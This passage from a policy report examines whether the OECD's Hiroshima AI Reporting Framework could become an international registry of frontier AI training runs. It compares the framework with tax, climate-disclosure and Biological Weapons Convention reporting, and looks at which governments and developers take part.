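So the voluntary reports were widespread but thin when the official standard arrived. In June 2023 the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), a sister of the board that writes the accounting standards used in much of the world, issued two standards. The climate standard requires companies to report specific metrics, such as greenhouse gas emissions, along with climate risks and scenario analysis. The FSB treated the standards as the culmination of the task force's work and disbanded the task force that October. The ISSB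 had rewritten the task force's content as requirements, and governments then decided which companies had to comply.

The number of jurisdictions that had adopted the standards rose from 21 on 1 January 2026 to 28 on 22 April and 35 on 22 July (S&P Global, 2026). These totals include voluntary adoption, so they overstate the number of places where companies must report. According to a table on IAS Plus, Deloitte's accounting website, Chile makes its version mandatory from January 2026 for companies that sell securities to the public, while Canada has issued local standards but has no known date for requiring them. Neither country had a proposal to make outside checks of the reports compulsory.

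Several governments have pulled back. In June 2026, according to the trade newsletter One Stop ESG, Brazil replaced mandatory reporting under the standards with "comply or explain", which lets a company give reasons for not reporting. The EU has cut the number of companies that must report on sustainability, the United States has proposed rescinding federal climate rules, and New Zealand's version will not become mandatory until 2033. An official form can lose that status, as happened with President Biden's reporting duty for training runs.

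The order of events does not clearly show that voluntary reporting led to the law. In its progress report of October 2023, the FSB found that all its member jurisdictions had requirements, guidance or expectations on climate disclosure, or had taken steps towards them. A year earlier, nearly all had done so or had plans to. Some of the rise from 18% to 58% was probably due to companies preparing for rules they expected. Government pressure may have improved the voluntary reports as much as the reports encouraged governments to act.

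The climate case is moderately encouraging for the Hiroshima framework, whose first reports were also uneven. It suggests that a government can build on a form before companies fill it in well. The Hiroshima framework is also less than two years old, while the task force's recommendations were already three years old when fewer than a fifth of companies followed even five of them. But no regulator has announced plans to require Hiroshima reports, so companies have no such rule to prepare for.

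### The forms under the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. To make up for this, its member states agreed to send each other confidence-building forms every year, starting in 1987. The forms cover subjects such as high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks and vaccine factories. Each government fills in its own forms, and nobody has the authority to verify them.

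In recent years roughly half of the Biological Weapons Convention's member states have sent in a form. *BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, a Johns Hopkins University study by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, calls the forms a promising tool but lists four weaknesses: low participation, doubts about whether the answers are complete and accurate, very little analysis, and restricted access to many submissions. The public can read a state's form only if that state consents, according to *CBM statistics* (2024), a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

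Confidence-building forms get little analysis. Tax reports go to officials who have to choose which companies to audit, so those officials have a reason to read them and to complain if a figure looks wrong. Few readers of confidence-building forms have a similar reason, so states gain little by filling them in carefully and risk little by leaving gaps or sending nothing.

The forms do have some value for the states that complete them. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025) covers a working group's discussion of the subject in Geneva in August 2025. In another report from that session, CBW Events notes that preparing a return can help a government carry out its obligations at home. Fujitsu and Rakuten described much the same benefit from preparing Hiroshima reports. This benefit has not made the convention's forms a reliable check on anyone.

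Governments have disagreed for years about whether voluntary transparency measures distract from formal verification or help test ideas that could later become verification. The working group has to consider both kinds of measure, and its mandate extends to legally binding ones, according to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute. The United Nations (2025) recorded that states were still working on draft measures during the August 2025 session, in a "rolling text", a negotiating document that changes as the talks go on.

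The same arguments could be made for and against using the Hiroshima form for frontier AI. The record so far fits the critics' view better, since the convention's forms have existed for nearly four decades without developing into verification. The forms may not have caused the delay, because states that did not want inspections would probably have resisted them anyway. But the case shows that a form can last for decades, with an annual round, a website and periodic talk of reform, without becoming official in any useful sense.

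### Which conditions the Hiroshima framework meets

The table sets the three cases beside the Hiroshima framework.

| Condition | Tax reports | Climate disclosure | Biological weapons forms | Hiroshima framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Yes, in over 120 jurisdictions | In some of the adopting countries | States agreed to file, but face no penalty | None |
| Route between governments | Confidential exchange | Unnecessary, since reports are public | States share forms, many of them with restricted access | None, since reports are public |
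| Comparable fields | Eight figures per country, in XML | Defined metrics such as emissions | Mostly descriptions | Tick-boxes and free text |
| Owner of the standard | OECD | ISSB | The member states together | OECD, for the G7 |
| Readers who act on the answers | Tax authorities | Investors | Few | Few |

The framework's strongest point is that the OECD already runs it. The OECD has done this kind of work before, in tax, and governments would have trouble finding a body with more relevant experience to maintain a common AI form. However, the tax work had the backing of a far wider group of governments than the G7.

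The Hiroshima framework is about halfway to having comparable fields. Version 2.0 lets readers count ticked boxes, but a computer cannot compare two companies' explanations of when a risk becomes unreasonable. This probably matters less than it did in tax, because only a handful of companies train models that a registry would list, so an official could read every report. Officials would still need shared definitions, though a shared XML format would only be a convenience.

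No law requires developers to report under the framework, and the climate case points to the easiest way to change that. A standard-setter, possibly the OECD itself, could turn the parts that suit official use into precise requirements, and legislatures could refer to these in their existing laws without making the whole questionnaire compulsory. The EU, New York and California already require developers to publish or submit safety information, but their laws have no common text to refer to.

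An **exchange agreement** is much harder to supply. For its tax agreement, the OECD relied on an existing treaty, the Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters, which already allowed authorities to swap information automatically, and it took most of the wording from an earlier agreement on financial accounts. AI regulators have no such treaty, and legal limits on sharing confidential filings would stop many of them from improvising one. The tax exchange also runs between national authorities, whereas in the United States the binding AI filings go to state offices in Albany and Sacramento, which have no obvious counterpart abroad.

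Public and confidential information might therefore need different routes. The climate route would suit descriptions of governance and testing, which companies already publish in their Hiroshima reports. Details of an unreleased model would need something like the tax route. If governments asked for such a system now and moved as fast as they did on tax, they would first exchange information around the end of 2031. They might move faster, since far fewer companies are involved, or they might never reach agreement.

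Copying the tax system would also not produce a registry in the sense used here, because each authority holds the reports it is entitled to receive and no international body keeps the full set. That could be an advantage for AI, since a single store of every developer's secrets would attract spies. But no one could look up all the large training runs under way in the world, which would be a registry's main purpose.

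### Where the comparisons break down

Timing is the weakest part of the tax comparison. A group whose financial year ended on 31 December 2025 has until 31 December 2026 to file, and the other authorities should receive the report by 31 March 2027. They could then be learning about business the group did in January 2025, more than two years earlier. That delay is tolerable for choosing whom to audit, because the tax will still be owed. But a government that learned about a dangerous training run two years late could use the information only as a historical record.

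AI reporting also differs from financial and climate reporting in what it has to measure. Accountants agreed long ago on what revenue is, and companies already had to calculate it before anyone designed the reporting template. Emissions are harder to measure, but they are still a quantity. Developers have no agreed unit for how dangerous a model is or how well its safeguards work, so a common AI form could standardise the compute used in a training run far sooner than the results of a model's safety tests.

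AI reporting is closer to biological weapons reporting than to tax reporting in its need for secrecy. A leaked tax report might embarrass a company, but a leaked filing on an unreleased model's ability to attack computer networks, or on the building where its weights are stored, could help a criminal or a hostile state. Governments restrict access to many of the biological weapons forms, so fewer people can find mistakes in them. An AI registry would face the same choice between exposing its contents and having too few readers to catch mistakes.

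The enforcement that works in tax might transfer better than any of this. Countries can require a local subsidiary to file when the parent company's home tax authority doesn't send them the parent's report. A country with a large market could likewise require any developer selling there to file the common form, whatever the developer's own government had decided. This approach would be weakest against a company that uses its most capable model only internally, in its own country, and sells nothing abroad.

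## Which governments and developers would take part

A registry built on the Hiroshima form would cover only developers that are eligible under the OECD's rules and choose to file. Those rules exclude developers based in China. Meta and xAI, two large American developers, are eligible but have never filed.

### Where a filer can be based

Organisations in at least 50 countries can file, because the OECD requires only that their country belong to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), or adhere to the Recommendation on AI. GPAI has 46 member countries, including all 38 OECD members, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Egypt, Peru, Romania and Ukraine are outside GPAI but had adhered to the Recommendation by December 2023 (OECD, 2024). Romania's adherence allows MGOIT, the Romanian micro-enterprise, to file.

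Governments support the Hiroshima process through the Friends Group, which was formed in May 2024 and had 57 countries and the European Union as members in October 2025 (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community*, 2025). Members included the United States, India and the United Arab Emirates, but not China. By March 2026 the group had grown to 66 countries and regions (Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting*, 2026).

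Joining the Friends Group does not make a country's organisations eligible to file. Bogen and colleagues found that 13 members are excluded, seven of them in Southeast Asia. Saudi Arabia was not in the Friends Group in October 2025, but its organisations can file because the country joined GPAI in February 2026, as the OECD notes in its history of the partnership.

Version 2.0 does not seem to have changed this. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* kept the requirement that organisations be based in a qualifying jurisdiction, and the OECD did not mention eligibility among the changes it announced at the launch. The 35 organisations that filed in 2026 came from nine countries, none of them among the 13. A government can still make its own companies eligible by adhering to the Recommendation, and some may have done so since Bogen and colleagues checked.

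The exclusion affects some of the framework's most active supporters. Only 34 of the 66 Friends Group members attended its March 2026 meeting in Tokyo. Nine countries took part at ministerial level, and Japan was the only G7 member among them. The others included Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos and Malaysia, whose companies could not file reports.

Bogen and colleagues recommended opening the framework to organisations from every Friends Group country, which the OECD could do without changing the questions. Joining GPAI is a harder way for a country to make its organisations eligible, since the country must adhere to the Recommendation, show that it promotes responsible AI grounded in human rights, pay €20,000 a year and win the consensus of the existing members. Indonesia and Thailand are applying to join the OECD itself, and membership would also make their companies eligible.

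### The developers that have never filed

Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the OECD's list of reports as of 30 November 2026. DeepSeek and Alibaba are Chinese, and China meets none of the three conditions. The OECD's published rules do not define "based", so a Chinese company might argue that a subsidiary in Singapore qualifies. No organisation from Singapore has filed, so the OECD has not had to decide this.

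Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) lists the 13 companies that pledged in February 2025 to report, and Meta and xAI are not among them. Neither company had joined the Friends Group's community of partner organisations by October 2025, and neither was on the OECD's list of pledges in May 2026.

Meta knew the form well because it sat on the task force that helped develop it, but fewer than half of the task force's 17 members had filed a report when Bogen and colleagues counted. The public pledges of February 2025 worked better, since all 13 companies that made them filed by the end of that year.

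The OECD does not publish reasons for a company's absence, so any explanation is partly guesswork. Meta and xAI both signed the White House accord of September 2026, so they do not object to every voluntary commitment. They may be reluctant to file under the Hiroshima framework because filers have to publish a written account of their practices, which critics can later compare with events, as they can with OpenAI's 2025 report. They may also see no benefit in filing, which would be easier to change.

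### What might draw them in

Bogen and colleagues suggested that governments in the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, and large companies that buy AI, could favour suppliers with a "meaningful" Hiroshima report when deciding on contracts, partnerships and funding. Two months later the Friends Group agreed its plan for 2026, which contains no commitment on procurement. Neither this plan nor the OECD's launch announcements mentions a government that gives weight to a Hiroshima report in a tender or under a law.

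A procurement rule would most affect companies that want government customers, such as Cohere, and would matter much less to Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising. Officials would also have to decide which reports were meaningful, because the OECD does not judge them. If they checked only that a report existed, Anthropic's 10-page report from 2025, which is mostly links, would count as much as Microsoft's 60-page report.

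Recognition by regulators would probably be a stronger incentive for the largest developers, who would save work every year if a Hiroshima report could replace part of their legal filings. At a meeting in Washington in October 2026, Japanese and American business councils urged their governments to promote AI risk management based on the Hiroshima process, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese, U.S. Biz Leaders Call for AI Governance Cooperation*. They also wanted the two countries' AI safety institutes to cooperate, to avoid "a fragmented playing field", but did not offer to file anything in return.

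Governments have started only small parts of this work. Singapore's media regulator and Japan's communications ministry plan to map the Hiroshima Code of Conduct to the AI guide of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), whose working group on AI governance Singapore chairs. The mapping could help companies that follow the ASEAN guide see how much of the code they already meet, but those in Malaysia or Vietnam still can't file a report showing this.

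Customers could also ask their suppliers to file. Bogen and colleagues found that organisations that deploy AI remain largely unfamiliar with the framework, so few are likely to ask for a report. Version 2.0 may slowly change this by recruiting deployers, since a retailer that has filed its own report is more likely to ask why its model supplier hasn't. This would put pressure on companies that sell models to businesses, but hardly any on those that serve the public.

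### The G7 and the United States

Meeting in Paris under France's presidency in May 2026, the G7's digital ministers endorsed the revised framework the day after the OECD launched it. In their declaration, they called it "a key multi-stakeholder platform to advance coherence" in how organisations assess and report AI risks. They praised the growth in private participation and welcomed the Friends Group's expansion among developing countries, though the OECD's eligibility rules exclude companies from several of those countries.

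The United States agreed to this text, but not to everything. The energy consumption of AI was a key sticking point with the American delegation, according to Dawn's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact*. The Trump administration's willingness to object in these negotiations makes its support for the reporting framework a little more meaningful. Still, ministers can commend a voluntary scheme without intending to send any government's filings through it.

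The ministers also planned discussions between the OECD, other stakeholders and members of an international network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI, according to Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI*. These discussions could matter more to a registry than the praise. A common form can put companies' test results in one place, but the results are comparable only if the companies run similar tests.

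The administration's record suggests that it could accept a voluntary form run by the OECD, but not a duty to report training runs to an international registry. Its federal reviews of new models and its accord with AI companies are both voluntary, and it has tried to override the state laws that require filings. It had also not signed the September call for UN members to consider a new international body.

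The United States could still take part by exchanging AI filings through bilateral agreements. It already exchanges country-by-country tax reports this way, without having signed the multilateral agreement. It will also hold the G7 presidency in 2027, which will give it a large say in how much attention the framework gets.

### China and the bodies it prefers

China was not among the 42 countries that signed the OECD's Recommendation in May 2019, according to Agence Europe's *OECD adopts recommendation on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* (2019). It had still not adhered by December 2023. The content may not be the main obstacle, because China belongs to the G20, which in June 2019 endorsed AI principles that drew on the OECD's. China has also signed the OECD's agreement on exchanging tax information. It would find it harder to accept rules for its companies written by the G7,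 and any GPAI member could block China from joining that partnership.

China has meanwhile built alternatives, including the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which 29 countries agreed in July 2026 to establish in Shanghai. *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (Starr, 2026) lists Russia and Brazil among the founding members, along with Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar. Four of those five Southeast Asian countries had sent ministers to the Friends Group's meeting in Tokyo four months earlier.

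| Country | Organisations can file a Hiroshima report | In the Friends Group, October 2025 | Founding member of the Shanghai body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Yes | No, but observed the March 2026 meeting | Yes |
| China | No | No | Yes |
| India | Yes | Yes | No |
| Indonesia | No | Yes | Yes |
| Malaysia | No | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | No |
| Thailand | No | Yes | No |

These governments evidently don't see the two bodies as alternatives. But a company in Indonesia or Malaysia cannot report under the process its government supports. If the Shanghai body ever introduced a reporting form, it could let these companies use it from the start.

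China leads its own "friends group" at the United Nations, on international cooperation in building AI capacity, with Zambia as co-chair. More than 50 countries and international organisations attended its meeting on 5 May 2026, according to People's Daily Online's *「AIキャパシティ・ビルディング国際協力フレンズグループ」特別会合が国連本部で開催* (2026), a Japanese-language report from the website of the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper. The group focuses on helping countries that lack AI resources, which has little to do with reporting on frontier models.

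In September 2026 the United States and China announced a bilateral AI dialogue. If it lasts, they could warn each other about dangerous models without a third party holding the information. Other countries would learn only what the two governments chose to share.

### The UN and a second public record

The UN has the broadest membership, and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in July 2026. There, Partnership on AI, a non-profit with more than 150 partner organisations, announced two projects. The first is the Global AI Progress Hub, where organisations from several sectors will document what they are doing to make AI trustworthy. The second is an annual report that will then assess the evidence independently. Rebecca Finlay, who runs Partnership on AI, said the field has enough principles but lacks "proof".

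Partnership on AI's hub competes for the time of company staff who already fill in the Hiroshima form. The OECD calls its framework the only global one of its kind, and Partnership on AI promised that the hub would be the world's first public record of responsible AI in action. Both descriptions are generous, because the OECD excludes Chinese companies and the public will not have access to the hub until spring 2027. The hub's early contributors include BBC StoryWorks and a programme at New America, an American think tank, so it is even less focused on frontier models than the Hiroshima framework.

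Presenting the hub at a UN meeting would not make it a UN channel. Governments have not agreed to send it anything, and a non-profit would have trouble getting confidential filings from them.

### Starting without China

Supporters of starting with willing countries can point out that this would already cover many frontier developers. The OECD's members include the United States, France, Canada, South Korea and Japan, and some of the largest American developers already file Hiroshima reports. Through a registry limited to these countries, the Canadian government could learn about a training run in Texas that it might otherwise not hear about until the company launched the model. The registry could also include some Chinese models, because the European and New York laws cover foreign developers whose models are available there.

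Such a group could also attract other governments later if only those that contributed entries could read them. China's signature on the tax agreement shows that it can accept an OECD format when it wants the information. However, the tax reports contain past revenue and profits, and China would reveal much more sensitive information by declaring an unreleased model or the data centre that trained it.

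The case against starting without China is strongest if the registry is meant to check compliance with an agreement. If the United States and its allies agreed to allow training runs above a certain size only under certain safeguards, the registry would show everyone whether American developers had complied, but it would not cover runs inside China unless the models went on sale abroad. An American government would come under pressure to leave as soon as a Chinese developer released a stronger model. By then, American companies would have disclosed their plans to dozens of governments, some of which also belong to the Shanghai body.

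China's absence would do less harm to a registry that only shares warnings about incidents. A Japanese hospital that uses an American model benefits from learning about a fault in that model even if Chinese developers don't report faults in theirs. A partial registry of this kind would therefore be worth having on its own, and it would give officials practice handling each other's filings before they tried anything more ambitious.

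If China did agree to exchange information, it could do so without the OECD. It already has a domestic filing system for AI, and could add a few agreed fields, such as a model identifier, the compute used and the date training began, then pass the entries directly to other governments. A short list of fields would be easier for China to adopt than a questionnaire the G7 designed around its own code of conduct.
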